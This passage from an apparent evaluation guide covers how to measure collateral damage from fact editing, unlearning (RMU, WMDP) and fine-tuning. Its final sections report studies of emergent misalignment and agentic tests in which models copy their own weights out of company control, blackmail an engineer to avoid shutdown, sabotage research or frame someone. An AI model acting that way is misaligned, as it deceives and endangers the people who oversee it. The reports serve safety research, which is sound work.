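Li and colleagues also conclude that editing affects different abilities about equally. If so, an evaluator could run MMLU alone and assume that reading and reasoning had changed by about as much. A single benchmark is enough to detect a complete collapse. After 100 ROME edits, any of the four benchmarks would have shown that Llama 2 had stopped working.

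Testing only on MMLU is not enough to detect early damage from fact edits. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama 2's scores had fallen, relative to the original model's, by 3% on MMLU, 6% on BBH, 9% on CSQA and 32% on GSM8K, which tests arithmetic word problems.

GSM8K accuracy doesn't always drop first, though. After ten PMET edits, Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 69.5% to 37.9% on CSQA but barely changed on MMLU (62.3% to 62.0%) and GSM8K (40.0% to 40.9%). After twenty edits, all the scores were zero. The CSQA drop was the only clear warning of this collapse, although it might have come partly from badly formatted answers.

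Damage appears even earlier in individual replies. Li and colleagues show a GSM8K problem about a program downloaded 60 times in its first month, three times as often in the second, and 30% less than that in the third. The unedited Llama 2 correctly gave the total as 366. After 50 MEMIT edits it answered 306, and after 100 it answered 126. Overall GSM8K accuracy was slightly higher after 50 edits than before, so the overall score did not show this new error.

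### Editing thousands of facts

More recent methods try to confine edits to directions that other knowledge does not use. The best known is AlphaEdit (2025). According to *FisherEdit* (2026), AlphaEdit collects keys from existing knowledge, measures how strongly they use each direction, and treats the directions above a threshold as occupied. It then removes the part of the edit that acts on those directions. If no existing key had any component along the remaining directions, the edit would leave existing knowledge unchanged.

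In practice, existing knowledge uses nearly every direction at least slightly. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) adds that AlphaEdit estimates the free directions from a limited sample of keys. Each edit therefore leaks a little into existing knowledge. In the *BetaEdit* study, AlphaEdit's leakage in Llama 3 8B kept growing over 2,000 edits and often exceeded that of MEMIT, which doesn't restrict edits to free directions. The study's own method adds a penalty for leakage and also protects earlier edits. It still worked after 10,000 edits, when most other editing methods had success rates near zero.

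Protecting facts may not be enough to protect a model's other abilities. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) argues that repeated edits mainly disturb directions associated with general abilities. In its experiments, the editing method AlphaEdit withstood more edits than the other established methods, but the model's general abilities still collapsed eventually. *ManiEdit* (2026) found that neither a penalty nor a uniform restriction on directions reliably protected both original and edited knowledge. It got its best results by combining the two.

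How a method treats earlier edits also affects how quickly damage builds up. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, compare three approaches. The first ignores earlier edits. The second makes each new change smaller where it overlaps with them. The third, which they call batch-equivalent, recalculates the total change so that it matches the result of inserting all the facts at once. Their simplest example reduces the matrix to a single number and makes every edit push it the same way. If the desired shift is 1 each time, their formulas give these total changes:

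| Edits | Ignoring earlier edits | Allowing for earlier edits | Batch-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 6.5 | 1.0 |

This is a worst case, since real edits push in different directions, but the methods ranked in the same order on real models. Methods that ignored earlier edits damaged language ability within a few hundred edits, and methods that accounted for them could fail after a few thousand. RECT and three similar remedies delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits. The batch-equivalent method still worked after 10,000 edits.

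Other recent methods have reached similar or larger numbers:

- *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) applied 20,877 edits and tracked GLUE-style tasks, which are short tests of language understanding. Most scores stayed stable, while earlier methods fell to near zero within about 4,000 edits.
- *EngramEdit* (2026) changes stored vectors for short word sequences. After 5,000 edits, the model kept more than 96% of its average score on six tasks.
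- *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that its own method, StableEdit, stayed close to the unedited model on every task tested, and that an earlier method, RLEdit, also largely preserved general abilities. When Liu and colleagues applied RLEdit one fact at a time, however, its success rate fell to zero by 6,000 edits.

In both the norm-anchor and EngramEdit studies, the score on MRPC, a test of recognizing whether two sentences mean the same thing, fell noticeably more than the others. Averages can hide such a loss. If six tasks start with equal scores, a 4% fall in the average could mean that one task lost 24% and the others lost nothing.

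The 10,000-edit result also needs some caution. With the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT, Qwen3 8B scored 72.5% on MMLU after 1,000 CounterFact edits and 70.5% after 10,000. All reported accuracies are multiples of half a point, which suggests only about 200 questions per benchmark. If 14% of answers flipped, the 90% interval for the change in score would run from about −6 to +2 points. The detailed results begin at 1,000 edits, so they don't show how much the first 1,000 reduced accuracy. The other general tests in that study cover sentiment, grammar and inference between sentences. None requires written calculation, the ability that declined most under MEMIT in Li and colleagues' Llama 2 tests.

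### Planning the check

A clean result after one edit is weak evidence that the model will be undamaged after 1,000. Suppose each edit lowers MMLU accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. After one edit, the loss is about three questions out of 14,079, too few to distinguish from noise. After 1,000 edits, the loss would be 20 points, even if later edits did no more harm than the first. The damage can also accelerate, as it did with ROME between 20 and 50 edits.

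The evaluator should therefore test the original model and then the edited one after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 edits, using the same questions each time:

| Checkpoint | What to do |
|---|---|
| 1 edit | Repeat the test with, say, 50 different facts, restoring the original weights each time, because one fact may not be typical. |
| 10 edits | Run the three editing tests, GSM8K, CSQA and the high-school part of RACE, and read some of the replies. |
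| 100 edits | Repeat these tests, add MMLU, and count flips against the original model. |
| 1,000 edits | Run everything again, including the editing tests for the first ten facts. |

Retesting the first facts matters because later edits can overwrite them. *HiEdit* (2026) found that after thousands of edits, competing methods often failed, especially on the earliest facts. Testing whether the edits worked also helps detect a method that leaves general abilities intact because it hasn't changed anything. Li and colleagues' benchmark tables, for example, don't show whether MEND's 1,000 edits had worked. In Liu and colleagues' tests, MEND's success rate had fallen to zero by 300 edits.

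Frequent testing need not take long. Testing Llama 2 7B took Li and colleagues 103 minutes on MMLU with generated answers, 26 on CSQA and only 5 on GSM8K. Reading the replies takes longer but can reveal changes that no score measures, such as when one model drifted to unrelated topics after ten edits.

The evaluator should apply the edits exactly as the developer will. Inserting a thousand facts together can have a very different effect from inserting them one by one, and even rounding errors matter. Liu and colleagues tested two mathematically identical versions of their method. After 10,000 edits, the version that updated its previous results at each step had a success rate of 81.2%, compared with 91.3% for the version that recalculated from the original weights.

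An evaluator who saves a copy of the weights every 50 edits can later find where a decline began. If the model passes at 100 edits and fails at 1,000, they can test the copy from 500 and keep halving the interval. A developer who expects to make 5,000 edits needs to test up to that number, because AlphaEdit and MEMIT both failed at around 2,000 in Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B.

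## Checking a model after unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove only the knowledge in the forget set, so the check needs one test whose score should fall and others whose scores should not. Useful knowledge is often closely related to the knowledge being removed. For example, a model that has forgotten how to make a virus more dangerous should still be able to explain how vaccines work.

### Gradient ascent and RMU

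Ordinary training changes a model's weights to lower its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. *Gradient ascent* applies the same procedure to the forget set in the opposite direction:

*θ* ← *θ* + *η* ∇*L*(forget set)

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *L* for the loss, ∇*L* for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and *η* for the step size. This rule does nothing to protect the model's other knowledge, and it has no natural stopping point, since the loss keeps growing as the probability of the forgotten text approaches zero. Many developers therefore add a *retain set*, texts that the model should keep predicting as before. Another option is Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), a more stable variant of gradient ascent that treats the forget texts as answers to avoid.

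RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) disturbs the model's activations instead. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced the method. It picks a random direction *u* and keeps it fixed. Training then moves the activations on forget texts towards a vector in that direction, while holding the activations on retain texts in place:

loss = mean ‖*h*(forget) − *cu*‖² + *α* × mean ‖*h*(retain) − *h*₀(retain)‖²

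The vector *h* is an activation in the changing model, and *h*₀ is the same activation in the original. The number *c* sets the length of the target vector, and *α* sets how strongly training preserves the model's behavior on the retain set. Training changes only three layers. Later layers can't process the displaced activations correctly, so the model answers questions about the forget set badly or writes gibberish.

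Li, Pan and colleagues used Wikipedia text as the retain set. They had also collected harmless biology papers and computing texts, but RMU worked better when the retain set did not resemble the forget set, because the model could learn from similar texts what it was supposed to forget. As a result, little in the training distinguished the parts of virology the model should keep from those it should forget.

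### WMDP for the target, MMLU for everything else

The usual test of forgetting is WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options. Publishing real weapons instructions would be dangerous, so experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to such instructions or is closely related to them. Researchers usually use MMLU as a proxy for everything the model should keep.

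The table shows RMU's original results from 2024, in percent, for three open models that were strong for their size at the time. Li, Pan and colleagues removed knowledge of biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry, because they weren't sure the gain in safety would justify the loss of general ability.

| Test | Zephyr 7B | Yi 34B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
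| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

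RMU was a clear advance over three earlier methods, which lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by 7 to 17 points and left more of the hazardous knowledge in place than RMU did. *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's web page about the project, describes MMLU accuracy as "nearly untouched" by an earlier version of the method. That is fair for the average, but accuracy fell sharply in two subjects.

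The average conceals those losses because it covers 57 subjects. In Zephyr, virology fell by 26.5 points and computer security by 20.0. If every subject counts equally, the two together lower the average by

(26.5 + 20.0)/57 = 0.8 points

which is most of the 1.0-point drop. Even if both subjects had fallen to zero, the average would have lost only about 2 points. A developer who accepts any loss smaller than 2 points would have come close to approving a model that couldn't answer a single virology question.

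The contrast is greater after correcting for guessing. Zephyr lost 3% of its above-chance score on MMLU as a whole, 50% in computer security and 97% in virology. It lost 84% on WMDP's biology questions, which were the actual target. The virology figure is imprecise because each MMLU subject has few questions, but the score had clearly fallen to about chance. An evaluator should always report the subjects nearest to the target separately, and add more questions on them if possible.

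A model can also do fairly well on MMLU, which only requires picking answer letters, when it can barely hold a conversation. After unlearning with SCRUB, one of the earlier methods, Zephyr still scored 51.2% on MMLU, but its score on MT-Bench, where a judging model grades conversations from 1 to 10, fell from 7.33 to 1.43.

Researchers still use the two benchmarks together. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) tests a new unlearning method on WMDP and average MMLU accuracy, again with Wikipedia text as the retain set.

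### How damage spreads from the forget set

RMU's results come from one forget set for each field, so they can't show how damage usually spreads. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured this with 100 forget sets. They grouped Wikipedia passages with similar meanings into ten topics and drew ten sets of 50 passages from each topic. They then unlearned each set separately in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using three algorithms: gradient ascent without a retain set, NPO, and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate an adjusted version of its own predictions.

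After each run, Su and colleagues measured perplexity on the forget set, on other passages from the same topic, and on passages from the other nine topics. For gradient ascent on Llama, they also wrote a multiple-choice quiz about the passages, which the model had to answer from memory.

| Text | Perplexity after ÷ before | Quiz accuracy | Reported drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 61.4% → 52.1% | 9.3 points |
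| Same topic | 3.80 | 57.9% → 54.3% | 3.6 points |
| Other topics | 2.42 | 59.0% → 56.2% | 2.9 points |

Damage was smaller on texts less related to the forget set, but it didn't disappear. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so logarithms give a better comparison of the increases. The loss on unrelated topics rose about half as much as the loss on the texts the model was supposed to forget (ln 2.42 / ln 5.20 = 0.54). The loss on other texts about the same topic rose 81% as much.

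Although perplexity on the forget set had risen fivefold, the model still answered more than half of the quiz questions about it correctly. Gradient ascent had made the passages much less predictable without removing most of the facts in them. The 2.9-point drop on unrelated topics is small enough that a check with a few hundred MMLU questions could easily miss it.

NPO and UNDIAL did far less damage, but they also caused less forgetting. They raised perplexity on the forget set by factors of only 1.05 to 1.65, while gradient ascent raised it by a factor of 12.85 on Qwen. As with steering methods, their side effects can be compared fairly only when the methods have the same effect on the target.

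The damage also depended on the topic. Forgetting some topics harmed a wide range of others, and some topics were easier to harm. Su and colleagues used these differences to train a model that predicts damage before unlearning begins. They did not test RMU, which might limit the spread of damage because it protects retain texts.

### Knowledge holes

A developer can't tell from a rise in perplexity which questions the model can no longer answer. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for such questions. They define a *knowledge hole* as a sensible question whose answer isn't in the forget set, and which the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly.

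They looked for two kinds of hole. To find *adjacent* holes, they had a language model take keywords from the forget texts and write harmless questions using them. For example, if a forget text explained how to mix two substances into a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking.

Ko and colleagues searched for *latent* holes, which can lie further away, by using reinforcement learning to train Llama 2 7B to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. A judging model gave the highest reward when a valid question produced gibberish, and no reward when the question itself made no sense. Extra rewards for variety made Llama 2 less likely to repeat one successful question. GPT-4o mini then removed invalid questions and those answerable from the forget set.

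The table shows the share of replies graded 1 out of 10, the lowest grade, next to the benchmark results. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on mismatched answers.

| Method | Adjacent questions failed | Latent questions failed | MMLU | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.6 | 56.0 → 58.1 | 6.70 → 5.49 |
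| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.2 | 56.0 → 60.7 | 6.70 → 5.08 |
| NPO with a retain set | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5 → 53.6 | 56.0 → 57.5 | 6.70 → 6.04 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5 → 57.4 | 55.3 → 55.3 | 7.26 → 6.96 |

Before unlearning, at most 1% of the replies in any group received the lowest grade. The RMU model couldn't write a coherent answer when asked how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry.

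A failure rate as high as 98.7% was almost guaranteed, because Ko and colleagues kept only latent questions that had already produced the worst possible replies. The result proves that such questions exist, 74 of them in RMU's final set of 75, but doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would meet one. The adjacent questions are better evidence of how common the damage is, because the language model wrote them without seeing how the unlearned models would respond. RMU failed almost half the time on those questions, while its MMLU score fell by 1.1 points.

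MMLU covers different subjects from these probes and requires only a letter as an answer. The comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. Other standard tests detected some of the damage. The three methods other than RMU lowered MT-Bench scores by 0.7 to 1.6 points, and LLMU reduced accuracy on ARC's easier questions from 79.9% to 69.2%. An evaluator who ran only MMLU and TruthfulQA would have missed most of this.

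TruthfulQA scores rose under those three methods, probably because their retain set consisted of TruthfulQA questions. A benchmark can't be used to check for collateral damage if the model was trained on it.

Ko and colleagues tried two ways to repair the damage, and neither fully worked. When they fine-tuned the LLMU model on the questions they had found, it answered the adjacent questions well again, but some harmful answers also came back. In one version, 90% of its replies to the harmful prompts were harmful. They also tried adding the failed questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning. This kept harmful replies at zero, but after each of three rounds a new search found more questions, and the model failed between 87% and 95% of them. A check is therefore valid only for the exact model tested, and developers need to run a new search after each repair.

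*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of similar holes in models that also process images. It suggests that unlearning pictures of weapons could make a model worse at recognising tools or sports equipment, though nobody has yet tested this in these models.

### When harmful and harmless knowledge overlap

Removing one kind of knowledge while keeping another is especially hard in some fields. In software security, for example, an engineer checking whether a patch closes a flaw needs to understand the flaw, and so does an attacker. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) gives three reasons why unlearning one use of such knowledge tends to damage the other. The two uses share technical vocabulary. A model's early and middle layers represent them in similar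 ways, and differences in intent become clear mainly in later layers. Models also store more concepts than they have dimensions, so changing the weights for one concept disturbs others.

Researchers have built benchmarks for this problem, including BLUR and ConceptGuard. ConceptGuard contains 2,595 pairs, each with a harmful request and a harmless one from the same field. Because the two requests are so similar, the pairs test much more directly than MMLU whether unlearning removes harmful knowledge while leaving related harmless knowledge intact.

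Ronchetti's method is designed to protect the harmless half of each pair. Like AlphaEdit, it confines changes to directions that the model hardly uses for the protected material, which it finds by running the harmless requests through the model. The table shows results, in percent, for the version that trains on hazardous text, with the protected directions covering 95% of the harmless activations' variance.

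| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Complies with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 | 100 → 100 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 | 99.6 → 99.8 |

On Qwen, the method cut compliance with ConceptGuard's harmful requests from 22.5% to 3.9%, but the WMDP score barely changed. The model had become more likely to refuse but still recognised the right answers. After correcting for guessing, Granite lost 77% of its score on WMDP and 73% of its score on MMLU, so the unlearning was hardly selective.

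The last column doesn't show Granite's collapse because it counts a reply as a success whenever the model doesn't refuse. A confident but wrong answer about patching software would count as a success. ConceptGuard's harmless requests can show whether a model has lost knowledge only if someone also checks whether the replies are correct.

In Ronchetti's experiments, every set-up that substantially lowered WMDP accuracy also lowered MMLU accuracy. Protecting more directions preserved more of the MMLU score but left more hazardous knowledge in place. The experiments changed only one type of weight in the last quarter of each model's layers, so other methods may achieve a better balance. RMU did so on its 2024 models, at least by the overall MMLU score.

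A lower WMDP score doesn't prove the knowledge is gone. Li, Pan and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model unlearned with RMU on the cybersecurity forget set restored its performance. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught models facts about invented authors, then made them unlearn some. Adding a single steering vector recovered about half of the forgotten knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model.

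The effect of unlearning also depends on the language used. After Qwen had learned the facts in Turkish, unlearning them in English lowered its score on Turkish questions from 99 to 44, while unlearning them in Chinese lowered it only to 82. An evaluator should therefore test the target and its neighbours in every language that people will use with the model.

### Side effects that raise scores

Unlearning can also improve a benchmark score. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the random direction in RMU with one that corresponds to a concept, such as truthfulness. They found each direction in the original model by training a simple classifier on contrasting prompts. Unlearning then moved the model's activations on hazardous texts towards the concept.

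With the truthfulness direction, Zephyr's average WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, while its score on one version of TruthfulQA rose from 55.0% to 62.3%. A random direction caused almost the same amount of forgetting but raised the TruthfulQA score by only 0.9 points, so the extra gain came from the choice of direction.

The effect on mathematics was larger. Dang and colleagues performed unlearning with a direction that separates prompts with five worked examples from prompts with none. This raised Qwen 2.5 7B's GSM8K accuracy from 10.1% to 47.2% when the prompt contained no examples, but lowered its MMLU accuracy from 71.8% to 58.7%. The original model scored 81.8% on GSM8K when given five examples, so the unlearning probably made an existing ability easier to trigger. The average of the two benchmarks rises from 41% to 53%, which hides the 13-point loss on MMLU.

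Unlearning can drastically change a model's behaviour even when its scores on the usual pair of knowledge benchmarks, WMDP and MMLU, look good. Dang and colleagues used a refusal direction to lower Llama 3 8B's WMDP accuracy from 58.7% to 31.8%, and its MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. However, the model's refusal rate on harmless instructions rose from 3.8% to 100%.

Random directions can also damage a model. In one run, a random direction caused Mistral 7B to give no valid answer for 93% of positive film reviews when it was asked to classify reviews as positive or negative. The original model had always given a valid answer.

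### When a loss near the target counts as damage

Whether RMU's virology result is a failure or a success depends on what the developer wanted to remove. Li, Pan and colleagues wanted to remove expert knowledge useful for weapons but keep introductory virology, and they conclude that RMU "unlearns too much". A developer who wanted the model to know nothing about viruses could consider the same 25.9% a success.

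Ko and colleagues count a lost answer as a side effect only if the forget set doesn't contain it. This rule is easy to automate, but it depends on how carefully the forget set was assembled. RMU's biology forget set consisted of ordinary research papers, which were full of harmless information. When Ko and colleagues filtered their adjacent questions for RMU, only 105 of 1,000 remained, compared with 161 of 200 for the other methods. They attribute the difference to the harmless material in the papers. Many useful facts therefore counted as intended losses only because they appeared in the same papers as dangerous ones.

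A better rule is to ask what the knowledge would be used for, and to decide before seeing any results. Otherwise a developer can explain away every loss near the target as part of the plan. For a model that should no longer help anyone make viruses more dangerous, the decisions might look like this:

| Knowledge | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology questions | Should fall | They stand in for the target. |
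| How vaccines work and why flu vaccines change each year | Should stay | Patients and students need it, and it gives an attacker little help. |
| Laboratory safety rules | Should stay | They mainly prevent harm. |
| Laboratory methods for rebuilding viruses | Should fall in the public model | Vaccine researchers use them, but so could an attacker. |
| MMLU virology | Sort question by question | The section may contain both kinds of knowledge. |

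The fourth row has no answer that suits everyone. Li, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that removing cybersecurity knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They suggest giving the public the unlearned model and letting approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, work with the original. Approved users would then avoid the loss, which is intended only for the public. A developer without such an arrangement should count the loss to legitimate researchers as a harm of the unlearning, even if the benefits outweigh it.

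## Checking a fine-tuned model

Unlike unlearning, most fine-tuning is meant to add something to a model, such as coding skill or safer behavior. Training on one task can lower the model's score on another by overwriting weights that the other task depends on. It can also raise that score if both tasks need the same skill, such as working through a problem step by step. A short training run on little data may leave the other scores about the same.

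Fine-tuning also changes how a model writes, which can lower its test score even if its answers are as accurate as before. A model fine-tuned on code may answer a history question correctly but put the answer inside a Python program, where the test software can't find it.

### Lost knowledge and hidden knowledge

To find out whether a model has lost knowledge or merely stopped showing it, the evaluator can rerun the test with worked examples in the prompt. The examples show the model what form its answer should take. Both the original and the fine-tuned model need them, since examples may help the original too. Two invented results, in percent, show how to read the comparison:

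| Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with examples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 70 → 50 | 72 → 70 | The model still has most of the knowledge but doesn't show it under the plain prompt. |
| 70 → 50 | 72 → 53 | The model has probably lost the knowledge. |

Harmon and colleagues made this comparison with models whose developers had trained them further on large collections of code or mathematics. The models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when given a chat-style prompt and no examples, but much less when given examples. The coding models had often added code after their answers or put the answers inside it.

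A score that recovers shows that the model still has the knowledge, but a score that stays low doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because a steering vector may still recover it, as Xiang and colleagues found after unlearning. Worked examples are also unsuitable for tests of truthfulness or safety, because they would show the model how to behave. Harmon and colleagues suggest trying examples that demonstrate only the answer format.

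Hidden knowledge is still a loss to a user who never puts examples in the prompt. The evaluator should therefore report both scores.

### Where forgetting concentrated

Harmon and colleagues studied nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 benchmarks that they divided into almost 100 subdomains. The training included *instruction tuning*, which teaches a *base model* (one trained only to predict text) to respond to requests, and *reasoning training*, which teaches a model to write out its reasoning at length before it answers.

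The table shows the percentage of questions that a model stopped answering correctly and the percentage that it started answering correctly. Both percentages are corrected for lucky guesses, as described earlier.

| Model and training | All tests: lost / gained | Culture | Knowledge | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction tuning | 8.2 / 11.0 | 16.5 / 5.2 | 15.0 / 7.5 | 8.4 / 14.6 | 4.2 / 19.0 |
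| QwQ 32B, reasoning training from a base model | 5.4 / 10.3 | 15.7 / 2.9 | 13.2 / 9.0 | 2.8 / 11.8 | 1.5 / 22.5 |
| s1.1 32B, reasoning training on a small dataset | 3.9 / 6.2 | 7.5 / 4.6 | 2.3 / 11.3 | 2.8 / 5.7 | 3.2 / 9.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, further pretraining on code | 7.6 / 6.2 | 10.9 / 10.0 | 6.0 / 5.4 | 9.5 / 9.7 | 7.4 / 3.2 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B, reasoning training on code | 17.7 / 6.7 | 21.8 / 5.1 | 11.9 / 5.0 | 14.3 / 13.7 | 16.6 / 10.4 |

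Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. When training started from a base model, most losses were in culture and knowledge, and most gains were in mathematics and logic. Forgetting was usually lower in larger models. In the s1.1 family, the share of lost answers fell from 7.7% at 7 billion parameters to 3.9% at 32 billion.

The category names are broader than the tests they cover. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one about sport and one about recommending films. "Knowledge" combines general-knowledge questions with counting objects and understanding short stories. The 19 MMLU subjects on history, law, philosophy and similar fields form a separate category, in which QwQ lost only 3.1% of answers. Harmon and colleagues also grouped tests that showed similar patterns of forgetting and improvement, which makes the categories look more distinct than groups chosen in advance would. Forgetting was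 much worse on a few tests than on the rest, but this is weak evidence that post-training erases cultural knowledge in general.

The test set-up also explains part of the gains in mathematics. On the seven of the nine mathematics tests that come from MMLU, the tuned models wrote out their reasoning, while the base models' prompts contained worked examples without reasoning. Some of Qwen's 19% gain may come from this difference. The comparison for s1.1 is fairer, because both it and the instruction-tuned model it started from wrote out their reasoning. s1.1 still gained three times as many correct mathematics answers as it lost.

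Some of the largest losses probably come more from changes in how models write their answers than from forgotten knowledge. The Nemotron coding models, for example, often embedded their answers in Python code. OpenMath2, which is Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics, lost 17.1% of its answers in the mathematics category and gained only 6.9%. Training on mathematics is unlikely to make a model forget it, so a new way of writing answers is a more plausible cause.

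Very small changes also need checking. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, lost 1.3% of answers and gained 1.4%, not much more than the churn Kübler and colleagues found between runs of an unchanged model. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the training barely altered the model, because the model hardly improved on the mathematics tests that the training targeted.

A stable benchmark score may also cover only part of an intervention. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to withdraw or correct doubtful claims. They report 58% fewer hallucinations and no loss on standard benchmarks. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. The other 48 depended on classifiers that read the model's activations and prompted it to correct itself. The check for damage to other abilities needs to run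 with those classifiers on, just as a check on a steering vector needs to run with the vector applied.

### Why earlier studies found more forgetting

These losses are smaller than earlier research suggests. MMLU accuracy fell by 5 to 13 points in Luo and colleagues' earlier experiment, for example. Qwen 2.5 7B gained more correct answers than it lost from instruction tuning.

The main difference is probably the training data. Many earlier experiments trained a model on one narrow task after another, with nothing to keep older skills in use, while commercial developers usually mix many kinds of example. Harmon and colleagues' study includes two models that started from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 7B. OpenThinker3, trained on a broader mix, lost 8.4% of answers, and the Nemotron coding model lost 17.7%. Part of that gap comes from answer format, and the two training runs differed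 in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of more varied data.

The choice of models may also matter. Harmon and colleagues tested finished models that developers had chosen to publish, and developers are less likely to publish a run that went badly. Someone fine-tuning a model on a single task for the first time should expect results closer to those of the earlier experiments.

One proposed remedy is to average the weights from before and after training:

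*θ*(merged) = *α* *θ*(before) + (1 − *α*) *θ*(after)

Harmon and colleagues found that merging did not reliably help. It gave one version of OpenThinker small gains, but OpenThinker3 began to repeat words and often gave no final answer. They suggest that the two sets of weights had become too different.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Capability benchmarks are designed to measure whether a model can find the right answer, not how it will treat a user. A model could advise someone to put their emergency savings into volatile investments and still answer MMLU's economics questions correctly.

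Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem in *Emergent Misalignment* by fine-tuning models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained security flaws. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then behaved in toxic and harmful ways on prompts unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B. It did not appear when the researchers trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material. Neither training on code nor the flaws themselves were therefore enough to cause the change. It seems to have depended on the assistant slipping flawed code to users who hadn't asked for it.

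OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong advice in any field caused more misalignment than insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to remove from training data.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) later replicated the effect in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 18,447 conversations containing risky advice about money, medicine and extreme sports. Without any protective measure, the model gave misaligned replies to 49% of new questions in those fields. Its average rate was 41% on six broader tests, which included asking about its goals, making forbidden requests, and offering it a chance to copy its own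 weights out of the company's control. One version they tested before the risky-advice training had rates of 0% and 2%, respectively.

Mixing in ordinary data can prevent much of this. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six smaller models on the same kinds of bad advice, but half of each dataset was ordinary chat. Only one of the six became significantly misaligned on unrelated questions, at a rate of 18% (±8 points). The researchers credit the chat data, since the advice had caused broad misalignment in earlier work.

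To look for such changes, evaluators ask the model open-ended questions and have another model grade the replies. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses 56 such questions. One GPT-4o judge rates each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and a second rates its coherence. The researchers discard replies that score below 50 for coherence, so that gibberish doesn't count as misalignment. They give refusals full marks for alignment.

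Both rules make sense, but they can mislead if the evaluator reports only the final rate. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, and one that produces a lot of gibberish would be judged on the few replies that remain. The evaluator should report the number of refusals and discarded replies before and after fine-tuning, and include harmless requests in the test that the model should answer.

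### Training that improves conduct elsewhere

Good conduct can also generalize beyond the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used tests in which a model acts as an agent in a fictional company and can reach its goal by unethical means. In one test, it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

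| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI in similar dilemmas behaves acceptably | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning in the replies | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| An AI advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

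The advice examples worked as well as a set of texts 28 times larger that closely resembled the test. In those examples the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, with no tools to use and no shutdown to avoid. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The rate rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

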